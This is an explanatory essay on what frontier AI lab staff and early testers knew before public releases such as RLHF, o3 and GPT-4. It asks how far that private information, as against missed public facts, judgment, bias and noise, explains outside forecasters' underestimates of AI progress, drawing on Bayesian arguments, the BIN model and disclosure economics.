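# What frontier AI lab staff knew in advance, and how far it explains outside forecasters' underestimates

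## What lab staff can know before forecasters do

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models spend months inside the company before release (Delaney and Acharya, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, 2025), so staff can see a jump in ability well before the public does. Outside forecasters mostly lack that view, and they have often underestimated progress. For example, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) asked respondents for the best score any AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. When the survey opened in November 2024, the best score was 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a score of about 25%. Among respondents who had answered before that day, the median forecast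 for the end of 2025 was lower than o3's score.

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models released at different times. The median forecast is the middle one when the forecasts are ranked by size. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reviewed the survey a year later, reports that 73% of the 421 respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI.

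Somebody at OpenAI knew the o3 score before 20 December. The forecasters may have missed because they lacked information that OpenAI's staff had, but that depends on exactly what the staff knew and how the forecasters would have used it.

### Four kinds of foreknowledge

A person who "knew about" a new method may have known that the idea existed, that it worked in a measured test, that the lab was going to put serious money, staff and computing power into scaling it up, or when the public would get it. Someone can know any one of these without knowing the others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how large the gaps between them can be.

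RLHF trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried it on Atari games and simulated robots. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. From the replies they fitted a reward function, a formula that gives each moment of behaviour a number. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for two clips, the formula has to make

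P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

agree as well as possible with what people actually chose. Equal totals mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, then pushed the system towards behaviour with a high predicted reward. About an hour of human judgments was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The paper's authors came from both OpenAI and DeepMind, and anyone could read it. So the idea was public from 2017.

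It was still unclear how well the method would work on a large language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Contractors first wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which scored GPT-3's answers during reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two versions were the same size, people preferred the new one 85% of the time.

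An outsider could not have predicted that number from the 2017 paper, or from published work on the nearest alternative, instruction tuning. In instruction tuning, researchers train a model on many existing language tasks, each with a written instruction attached. Several groups had reported that this helps a model with tasks it has not seen. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two public collections of this kind. Against a common baseline, the two resulting models won 27% and 30% of comparisons, and the RLHF model, which OpenAI called InstructGPT, won 73%. Some outsiders had limited early access, because OpenAI let customers try earlier versions of InstructGPT on its website before the paper came out. Those versions had learned only from the contractors' written answers, without the reinforcement learning.

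Readers also could not learn from the paper what OpenAI would do next. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, to the public in November 2022. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, later said the board had learned of the launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Toner was a party to the board's dispute with Sam Altman, the chief executive, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, the people with formal authority over the company did not know the launch date in advance, even though they had access to the idea and the published result.

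Knowing a release date in advance is valuable by itself, and some people appear to have traded on that knowledge. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a website where users bet on future events, bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information, a technology news site. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee over the use of confidential information on such markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which relays a report in Wired. The same article describes 13 new accounts, all opened within 40 hours of the launch of OpenAI's browser, that staked $309,486 on its launch date. These betting patterns are suspicious but don't prove that anyone used inside information. But someone can win such a bet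 without knowing how good the product is, and a researcher who has watched a model solve hard problems for months may not know when the company will ship it.

A forecasting question about the best score *reported* by 31 December depends on what a lab publishes, while a question about what customers can use depends on what it releases. In 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Delaney and Acharya noted that August that the public would wait months more for it. OpenAI similarly published o3's scores when it announced the model, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) noted that day that the company had not explained how o3 works. o3 was a reasoning model, a language model trained through reinforcement learning to work through a long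 chain of thought before it answers. Outsiders had known about models of that type since September 2024, but in early December they did not have the measured result of training one harder.

### Three sources of error

A forecast can be too low for three reasons, and most real misses combine them. *Private information* is what a lab's staff or testers knew and the forecaster could not have learned from any public source. *Missed public information* is what had already been published but the forecaster did not use. *Judgment error* is a wrong forecast from facts the forecaster had, including a wrong allowance for what the labs may be hiding.

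The FrontierMath miss looks like the first of these, at least for those who answered in early December and on the assumption that OpenAI had run the test by then. (The 25% was OpenAI's own figure. The highest score in Epoch AI's tests of o3 was about 18.7%.)

Secrecy by the labs does not explain the underestimate on another question in the same survey, which asked about Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the outcome was 82%. Binksmith and colleagues later admitted that they had not known of a public result from the US government's AI Safety Institute, which had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The question therefore gave respondents a baseline that was too low. Respondents also made errors of judgment. Epoch AI read the few dozen written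 rationales and found that respondents tended to call the benchmark hard instead of extending the trend in its scores. Many also allowed too much for secrecy, arguing that a lab would be reluctant to publish a high hacking score because it would invite scrutiny.

People also overlook facts they have been given. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. The survey's background notes gave an estimated ceiling for each problem, and the ceilings average 1.82, but some respondents forecast a higher score than that. They expected too much progress rather than too little, but they made the same kind of mistake.

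Scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, is harder to classify. At the end of 2024, the best RE-Bench score, 0.61, belonged to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a very simple scaffold that let it run code and look at the results. The model made 128 separate 30-minute attempts at each problem, and only the best one counted. Anyone who could pay for access to the model could have built this scaffold. When better scaffolding raises the score of a model that is already public, outsiders could have discovered the gain by experiment. Failing to expect it is therefore an error of judgment, unless a lab had already measured the gain and not disclosed it.

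### The counterfactual question

The question, then, is a counterfactual one. Take a forecaster who missed, hold fixed everything about how that person reasons, and add the lab's unpublished results as they stood on the day of the forecast. How much smaller would the error have been? One can write the share of the miss that private information explains as

1 − (error with the lab's results) / (error without them).

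A share near 1 means the forecaster reasoned well and lacked only the facts, while a share near 0 means the facts would not have helped. The share can fall below 0 if the forecaster overreacts to the news and ends up further off than before.

Usually nobody can run this experiment, but Epoch AI came close on one survey question, which concerned revenue instead of benchmarks. Respondents forecast the combined annualized revenue (the current monthly rate times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated baseline. It listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The companies' finance staff presumably knew that at the time.

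Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. If they had also known the true starting figure of $6.4 billion and tripled it, they would have forecast $19.2 billion, which would have removed $3.2 billion, or 22%, of the shortfall. Tripling probably understates what they would have forecast a little, since the median forecast was already 3.4 times the figure in the survey. Applying that multiple to the true figure gives about $21.8 billion and removes 40% of the shortfall. In both cases, more than half of the shortfall remains. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, which no document inside any of the companies could have recorded in December 2024.

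Forecasters may learn far more about capability from an unpublished test result than from an up-to-date sales figure, so the revenue calculation may not carry over to capability forecasts. But it does show the form an answer has to take, and that missing information can cause part of an error while something else causes a larger part.

### Degrees of being inside

The counterfactual also needs to specify whose unpublished results the forecaster can see. The definitions that follow are simplifications. An insider is a person with access to a lab's unpublished results, and anyone else is an outsider. Lead time is the time between a result becoming known inside a lab and becoming public.

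Labs keep secrets from their own staff. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI thinks its being watched* (2025), which relays the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the company. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI showed the same line of work, then code-named Strawberry, to US officials, Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Shows ‘Strawberry’ AI to the Feds*. For some weeks, a federal official may have known more about o1 than an OpenAI engineer on another project did.

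Outside testers can also learn about results before forecasters do. When OpenAI presented o3, in a broadcast recorded in Willison's (2024) *Live blog*, the head of the foundation behind ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, said that his organisation had verified a score of 87.5%, against 32% for the best version of o1. The foundation's testers therefore knew the score before the audience did. Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, had less direct information: it knew that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before the o3 announcement. A forecaster who had known in November 2024 that OpenAI was buying hundreds of very hard mathematics problems might have guessed higher than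 one who had not.

Early access has continued. In 2026 OpenAI's staff reportedly spent about a month previewing GPT-5.6 to government agencies before a limited release to selected partners. This account comes from Newsquawk's *Trump Administration asks OpenAI to stagger release of new model*, a brief summary of a report in The Information.

Staff at one lab are largely outsiders to the others. The most useful discussion of this is *How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report that people at both OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, rules for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI, by contrast, kept its method for reasoning models to itself, and Buck has heard that its staff wrongly assumed the other companies already had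 it. Employees of US labs were also mostly surprised by how good DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, turned out to be, and the people who built ChatGPT did not foresee how popular it would be.

Buck works outside the labs but talks to their researchers all the time. Most of them share only what their employers would approve of, though someone occasionally lets slip what sounds like an important commercial secret. Buck and Anders think a technical employee probably knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and an outsider like Buck doesn't. Most people who fill in forecasting surveys have no friends at the labs, so they know even less than Buck does.

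## What missing information can and cannot explain

A survey respondent who hasn't seen the labs' unpublished results will usually forecast less accurately than someone who has, but won't necessarily underestimate progress. People can allow for what they don't know, and if they allow for it correctly, their overestimates and underestimates will cancel out over many forecasts.

### Why the errors should cancel

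Let Y be an outcome, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year. Let P be everything public on the day of the forecast and L the labs' unpublished results. E[Y | P] is the mean value of Y for someone who knows P and weighs it correctly. E[Y | P, L] is the mean for someone who also knows L. The law of iterated expectations, a standard identity in probability theory, relates the two:

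E[Y | P] = E[ E[Y | P, L] | P ]

A well-judged outside forecast equals the average of the forecasts insiders might be making, weighted by how likely each one is given public information. If outsiders expect the insiders' forecast to be higher on average than their own, they should raise their own now.

A related identity, the law of total variance, shows how much not knowing L adds to the expected squared error. The outsider's expected squared error equals the insider's plus the variance of the insider's forecast given what the outsider knows. A variance is never negative, so missing information makes errors larger on average, but it doesn't by itself push them in one direction.

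The best score inside the labs can't be lower than the best published score, so a forecaster who starts from the published score may start too low but never too high. Outsiders know this and can correct for it. If labs have typically been some months ahead, a careful forecaster adds some months of progress to the published figure. Forecasters can also allow for public facts they may have missed. A record can only go up, so a Cybench respondent who suspected that the survey's baseline was old could have treated it as a minimum.

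### A benchmark with a hidden method

Suppose that the best score on a benchmark will rise by 10 points this year if no lab has an unpublished method that helps, and by 50 points if one does. Lab staff know which is the case. Given everything public, the chance that such a method exists is 30%. The well-judged mean forecast is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 points.

This forecast is 12 points too high in 70% of such cases and 28 points too low in the other 30%. The errors average zero because 0.7 × 12 and 0.3 × 28 both equal 8.4.

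Many surveys ask for a median instead. A forecaster's median is the value that the outcome has at least a 50% chance of reaching and at least a 50% chance of not exceeding. Here the median is 10, because there is a 70% chance that the gain will be exactly 10. A third forecaster gives a mean, like the first, but thinks the chance of a hidden method is only 5%, so forecasts 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 50 = 12.

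| Forecast | If there is no hidden method (70%) | If there is one (30%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (mean, 30% chance) | 12 too high | 28 too low | 0 |
| 10 (median, 30% chance) | exactly right | 40 too low | 12 too low |
| 12 (mean, 5% chance) | 2 too high | 38 too low | 10 too low |

The forecaster who answers 10 has no false beliefs but still falls short by 12 points on average. An average shortfall is therefore poor evidence of bad judgment when people give medians and the possible outcomes include a few very large gains. Counting how often outcomes exceed forecasts is more useful. Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, so outcomes should exceed their medians no more than half the time. In this example, outcomes exceed the median 30% of the time.

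The forecaster who answers 12 may have read everything public, but makes a judgment error by underestimating how often labs have something large that they haven't published. The expected squared error is 436, of which 336 comes from not knowing whether the method exists and 100 from allowing too little for unpublished work. Missing information therefore accounts for most of the squared error, but the judgment error is the whole reason this forecaster's answer is too low on average.

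This complicates the counterfactual measure. Suppose the method exists and the 12-point forecast misses by 38 points. With the lab's results, the error would have been zero, so private information explains the whole miss. With the right allowance for secrecy, the error would have been 28 points, so better judgment would have removed 10 of the same 38 points. Because the two corrections overlap, they can't be treated as separate shares of a single miss. Only a series of forecasts can show whether the allowance for secrecy was wrong.

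A survey that collects only medians can't show it either, since someone who puts the chance of a hidden method at 5% and someone who puts it at 30% both have a median of 10. Their 90th percentiles would differ, with the first person giving 10 and the second 50.

Looking back only at the surprises is also misleading. In the cases where a hidden method turned up, even the best mean forecast was 28 points too low. Anyone who compares famous releases with earlier predictions will find underprediction, however good the forecasters were. The record also has to include periods when little was hidden.

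### One surprise or a dozen

A run of misses in the same direction is weaker evidence of bad judgment when the outcomes share a cause. If 12 independent outcomes each had a 50% chance of exceeding the forecaster's median, the chance that all 12 would do so is 1 in 4,096. But benchmark scores are not independent, because one new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science together. If a single hidden method decided all 12 outcomes, the chance that they would all exceed their medians is 1 in 2, and the 12 misses are no stronger evidence of bad judgment than one miss.

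Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. If every pair of errors has correlation r, then n questions tell us as much about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 12 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two.

It makes more sense, then, to count separate surprises than to count questions. Suppose there have been three, each from a different method. If the forecasters' medians were calibrated, the chance of three independent outcomes all landing above them would be 1 in 8. That is unusual, but not enough to show that the forecasters were biased. For someone who would have been equally struck by three outcomes below the medians, the relevant chance is 1 in 4. The chance of five independent outcomes all landing above the medians would be 1 in 32.

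This defence is available only to forecasters who allowed for the surprise. A forecaster who gave a 50-point gain a 30% chance can fairly call one such gain bad luck, but the excuse is weaker for someone who gave it 5%, and weaker still after each further surprise. Suppose forecasters start out thinking it equally likely that labs hide such a method either 5% or 30% of the time. One surprise is six times as probable under the higher rate, so it should raise their chance for the next one from 17.5% to about 26%. After two independent surprises, the odds favour the higher rate by 36 to 1. A forecaster who still allows only 5% at that point has ignored public evidence about secrecy.

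### Separating bias, information and noise

Researchers who have many forecasts can do better than counting misses. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model, BIN, that splits the errors in yes-or-no forecasts into bias, lack of information and noise.

They illustrate information, bias and noise with a coin. A researcher flips a fair coin twice and asks for the chance of two heads, which is 25%. A forecaster who has information about the first toss answers 0% or 50%, so the answers vary with the truth and still average 25%. A biased forecaster, who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, answers 36%. A forecaster who hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one also answers 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it is unrelated to the actual first toss.

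For real events, the model adds up all the signals, past and future, that bear on whether the event will happen. Call the total Z\*. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster works from a different total, Z, having missed some signals, misread others and picked up irrelevant ones. Both totals follow bell curves, given here with their mean and variance:

Z\* ~ Normal(μ\*, 1)

Z ~ Normal(μ\* + μ, γ + δ), with Cov(Z, Z\*) = γ

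The bias, μ, is how far the forecaster reads the signals too high or too low on average. The information, γ, is how closely the forecaster's reading moves with the truth, from 0 for someone who knows nothing relevant to 1 for someone who knows everything. The noise, δ, is variation in the reading that has nothing to do with the outcome. The forecaster then states the probability

p = Φ( Z / √(1 − γ) )

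where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. This last step assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew about them they would correct for them, and nobody could then tell a corrected forecaster from one with less information.

The argument about iterated expectations holds inside this model. Averaged over many questions, the stated probability works out at

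Φ( (μ\* + μ) / √(1 + δ) )

and γ has dropped out. A forecaster with less information gives the same average forecast as one with more. Bias does move the average and, less obviously, so does noise, which pulls it towards 50%. Take events that happen 80% of the time. An unbiased forecaster with a noise level of 1 gives them 72% on average. If AI systems usually pass the thresholds that survey questions set, plain inconsistency would make forecasts too low, without any secrecy or any prejudice against AI.

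Satopää and colleagues estimate the three quantities by comparing two groups who forecast the same events. They treat the members of a group as interchangeable and the events as independent. They start by treating all parameter values as equally likely, then use a simulation method called Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw thousands of sets of values, favouring those that fit the forecasts and outcomes well. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain the estimates are.

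They then split the difference in accuracy between the two groups into parts due to bias, information and noise. They measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. They replace one group's bias, information and noise with the other group's values, one at a time, and record how the expected score changes. The size of each change depends on the order of the replacements, so they average over all six orders.

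An extreme case shows why the order matters. A forecaster with no information and unlimited noise says 0% or 100% at random and scores 0.5 on events that happen half the time. Adding perfect information first changes nothing, because the forecasts stay random. Removing the noise first improves the score to 0.25, and adding the information then brings it to zero. Averaged over the two orders, removing noise accounts for three times as much of the improvement as adding information. A very noisy forecaster would therefore gain little from reading a lab's secret results.

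Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people answered geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts in their main analysis date from 30 days before each question closed. Superforecasters were the top 2% in a year's results, whom the organisers put into teams for the following year. On 140 questions, the model gave these estimates for untrained individuals and for superforecasters:

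| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (μ) | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information (γ) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise (δ) | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Actual Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Lower noise contributed most to the superforecasters' advantage, followed by lower bias and then more information. Across all the comparisons in the study, removing noise would have cut the weaker group's expected score by about half, while removing bias or supplying perfect information would each have cut it by about a quarter. The organisers chose superforecasters for their accuracy, not their access to secrets, so the rise in information from 0.32 to 0.60 presumably came from better use of what anyone could have found.

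The researchers arranged every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Most groups overestimated the probability of change, which happened only about a fifth of the time. So these results don't support the idea that low AI forecasts come from a general tendency to underestimate change.

The percentages deserve some caution because they divide up the improvement the model predicts, not the actual improvement. The superforecasters' three contributions add up to about 47% of the untrained group's expected score, but the actual scores in the table differ by about 58%. The model did detect the right differences in a small experiment where the researchers controlled what forecasters saw. People predicted the moves of computer players in a repeated game. Some saw extra rounds, some saw rounds with random errors, and some saw rounds with errors that were all in the same direction.

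### What a test on AI forecasts would need

An AI version would compare insiders with outsiders. According to its documentation, *Estimate a BIN (Bias, Information, Noise) model*, the BINtools software requires outcomes coded 1 or 0 and each group's probabilities for every event. A forecast of a benchmark score would have to be turned into a probability, such as the chance that some model will pass 50% by December. The geopolitical comparisons used 87 to 191 questions, with a median of 52 to 116 forecasters per group on each question. Insiders would have to record their answers on the same day as the outsiders, before the lab published, and would need their employers' permission.

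It is hard to find 100 AI questions that don't depend on the same few advances. The tournament's questions ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice, and forecasts on different events had an average correlation of only 0.12. Satopää and colleagues warn that dependent questions shrink the effective sample, comparing them to exam questions where one answer gives away another. They give macroeconomic indicators as an example of outcomes with a common cause, and AI benchmarks seem to be another. Ten thresholds on one benchmark would add very little information. Because the model assumes independence, it would treat a shared surprise as bias in the outsiders' forecasts if one hidden method raised every score in the sample. The questions would need to span several years, labs and training methods.

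Comparing two groups would also not separate private information from public information that people missed. The model's information term covers both, along with signals that don't exist yet, such as the result of a training run that nobody has started. Adding a third group, outsiders thoroughly briefed on everything published, could help. Comparing them with unbriefed outsiders would measure the effect of missed public information, and comparing them with insiders would measure the effect of what the labs hold back. The comparison with insiders would still be imperfect, because lab staff may be more optimistic about AI or better at judging it. It would be cleaner for a lab to show its unpublished results to randomly chosen members of a group and not to the others.

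*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the BIN model to forecasts by language models. It compared versions trained with different rewards against the untrained version, and found that the rewards improved accuracy through different mixtures of the BIN model's three components. This shows that the method works outside human tournaments, but the groups differed in training, not in access to secrets.

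Pooling outsiders' forecasts can make them more accurate, but it cannot reveal a result that none of the outsiders knows. Nor will averaging 400 forecasts correct the error if every forecaster allows too little for secrecy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues later applied the model to geopolitical forecasts in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. They found that simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and extracted more information from participants.

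### When silence is informative

The discussion so far has taken the chance of a hidden method as given, but a forecaster has to estimate it. One clue is that no lab has announced anything. Economists have studied what a buyer should infer when a seller stays quiet, and under some conditions the buyer should draw an extreme conclusion.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the seller gives no number, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Sellers can foresee this, so they reveal the true number.

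Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them. His proof uses the law of iterated expectations. Let θ be the product's quality, x the data and r(x) the salesman's report. The salesman could always reveal everything, so he conceals something only if the buyer's estimate ends up at least as high:

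E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x

But both sides average to E[θ] over all possible data. If one quantity is never below another and their averages are equal, the two must be equal. So the salesman gains nothing by concealing information, provided that the buyer understands his motives.

This reasoning would make AI forecasters very sceptical. A lab with a method worth 50 points would have said so, so silence means there is no method, and the right forecast is 10. But the conclusion depends on strong conditions, most of which don't hold for frontier labs. Grossman assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers can check it for free afterwards, and that they know the seller has the information. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, and doesn't explore the case where the buyer can't.

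Disclosure hurts labs because rivals can copy what they reveal. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarises a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which a manager pays a cost to disclose news, and so reveals it only if it is good enough to justify that cost. Silence can therefore mean anything from terrible news to moderately good news, but the best news still comes out. Outsiders may be worse informed about AI labs, because a lab's most valuable methods are often the ones it would lose most by sharing. OpenAI's secrecy about its reasoning method may be an example. If the harm from disclosure rises steeply with the size of the advance, a lab could stay silent about even a very large one.

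Outsiders also often don't know whether a lab has a result, since it may not have run the test yet. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold even news that would not affect their firm's future earnings. Part of the explanation in this line of work is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the more general point that the chain of inferences that forces sellers to disclose fails when the audience is unsure what the seller knows. And labs don't always want to look as capable as possible, which is why some Cybench respondents expected them to hold back high scores.

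How much silence should lower a forecast depends on how quickly labs announce what they have. Suppose that, before anyone takes the silence into account, the chance of a hidden method is 30%. Let d be the chance that a lab with such a method would have announced it by now. If no lab has announced one, Bayes' rule gives the chance that one exists anyway:

0.3 × (1 − d) / (0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7)

If labs always announce at once, d is 1, the chance of a hidden method falls to zero, and the forecast falls to 10. If they announce half the time, the chance is about 18% and the forecast about 17. If they never announce early, silence carries no information and the forecast stays at 22. The forecaster who allowed only 5% for a hidden method would have been right if d were about 0.88. The apparent bias against big surprises may therefore come from a specific, testable belief that labs publish nearly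 all their large advances promptly.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This fits a product launch, where a lab shows a few of the many benchmark scores it could have shown. A forecaster who treats those scores as typical of the model's abilities will be too optimistic about the tests the lab left out.

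### Hidden failures

Labs hide failures as well as successes, and a hidden failure makes outsiders' forecasts too high. Suppose a published idea looks promising, and outsiders reasonably give it a 60% chance of producing the 50-point gain and a 40% chance of leaving the gain at 10. Their mean forecast is 34 points. A lab then tries the idea at full scale, finds that it doesn't work, and doesn't publish the result. Its staff now expect 10 points, while outsiders keep expecting 34 until they hear otherwise or the year ends.

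These overpredictions balance the underpredictions in the law of iterated expectations. They attract less attention because labs don't hold launch events for methods that failed. A lab's silence can therefore be evidence of failure. If labs announced every success immediately and hid every failure, outsiders who ignored the silence would keep forecasting 34 in the cases where the answer was 10, so this kind of secrecy would make their forecasts too high.

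## RLHF, GPT-4 and scaffolding: what was published and what was held back

How much hidden work an outsider should allow for depends on how much the labs have hidden before and for how long, which has varied a lot between advances. OpenAI published most of the research behind RLHF as it went along, but only a limited group had access to GPT-4 for about seven months. Outsiders could often, but not always, build the same scaffolding themselves.

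### RLHF

After the 2017 experiments on games and simulated robots, OpenAI applied the method to language. In an early attempt in 2019, the contractors giving feedback disagreed with the researchers about what a good summary was, so the model learned to write summaries that the contractors liked and the researchers didn't. To address this, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained the contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). The contractors then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

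The team used Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster, and measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the poster's. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback did better than both. Part of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but people still preferred them about 65% of the time after a correction for length. It also summarised news articles well without any training on news. The team released its 64,832 comparisons and the code to run the smaller models.

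From September 2020, anyone could read that human feedback improved a model more than a tenfold increase in size did, at least on one task, and that it worked better on bigger models. But they couldn't tell how well it would work on the mix of requests customers send.

In January 2021 OpenAI gave customers an early instruction-following model through its API, the paid service that lets developers use its models in their own software. VentureBeat described this as a pilot with select customers. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on 27 January 2022. Its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), called RLHF an existing technique. In press coverage that day, Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) noted that the model still struggled with questions based on false premises, and Jan Leike, one of its developers, told Fortune (2022) that beta customers much preferred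 it.

The paper followed in March, with the comparisons in which people preferred InstructGPT even to a much larger GPT-3. These comparisons somewhat overstate what the training added, because GPT-3 needed careful prompting. When Ouyang and colleagues put a few worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, the InstructGPT of the same size won 71% of comparisons, down from 85% without them. A skilled user could therefore already get some of the improvement from the old model. OpenAI suggested that the new training mostly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data used to train GPT-3.

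| RLHF | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Idea published | June 2017 | Preference learning on games and robots (on summaries in September 2020) |
| Result known inside OpenAI | Not disclosed, but by January 2022 | InstructGPT beats much larger GPT-3 |
| First outsiders to try a version | January 2021 | Selected customers, using a model trained without reinforcement learning |
| Announcement | 27 January 2022 | Blog post, with the paper in March |
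| General access | November 2022 | ChatGPT |

OpenAI has not said when its staff first saw the key result, so the lead time is unknown. The company also held back some training details. In a footnote to the January announcement, it said that the models available to customers used a slightly different training method, which it would describe later. According to OpenAI's later index of its models for researchers, these versions were trained on human-written answers and highly rated model outputs, without reinforcement learning. The first one trained with reinforcement learning, text-davinci-003, reached customers on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. For most of that year, outsiders could read about how well RLHF worked but couldn't try it on a large OpenAI model.

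It isn't obvious that seeing the InstructGPT results in 2021 would have led anyone to raise their forecasts. Most forecasting questions about AI concern benchmark scores, and RLHF did little for those. InstructGPT got worse on some academic tests until the researchers changed the training to prevent it. On average, GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after RLHF.

Those results mattered more for predicting how many people would use a chatbot, and OpenAI's own staff got that wrong. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. Two months after its launch, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, according to two people who knew the figures. Some outside estimates were much higher, such as the 100 million for January cited in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere.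 Here’s where it came from* (2023). The reception also seems to have surprised outsiders who, like Buck, had already talked to such chatbots. Access to OpenAI's test results would not have fixed a forecast of ChatGPT's popularity.

### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said in the system card, a safety document accompanying its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

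Quite a few people outside OpenAI saw the model during that time. From August, OpenAI recruited outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. They covered fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education. Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also had an early version, and reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a paper published the week after the launch. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft released a public preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine without saying that it used GPT-4. The company confirmed on 14 March that the chatbot had been running on the model.

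| GPT-4 | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Idea published | 2017–2020 | Research showing that language models improve predictably with scale |
| Result known inside OpenAI | August 2022 | Training ends |
| First outsiders to see it | August–September 2022 | Outside testers and Bill Gates |
| Announcement | 14 March 2023 | Technical report and launch |
| General access | February–March 2023 | Bing preview, unnamed, then paying ChatGPT users |

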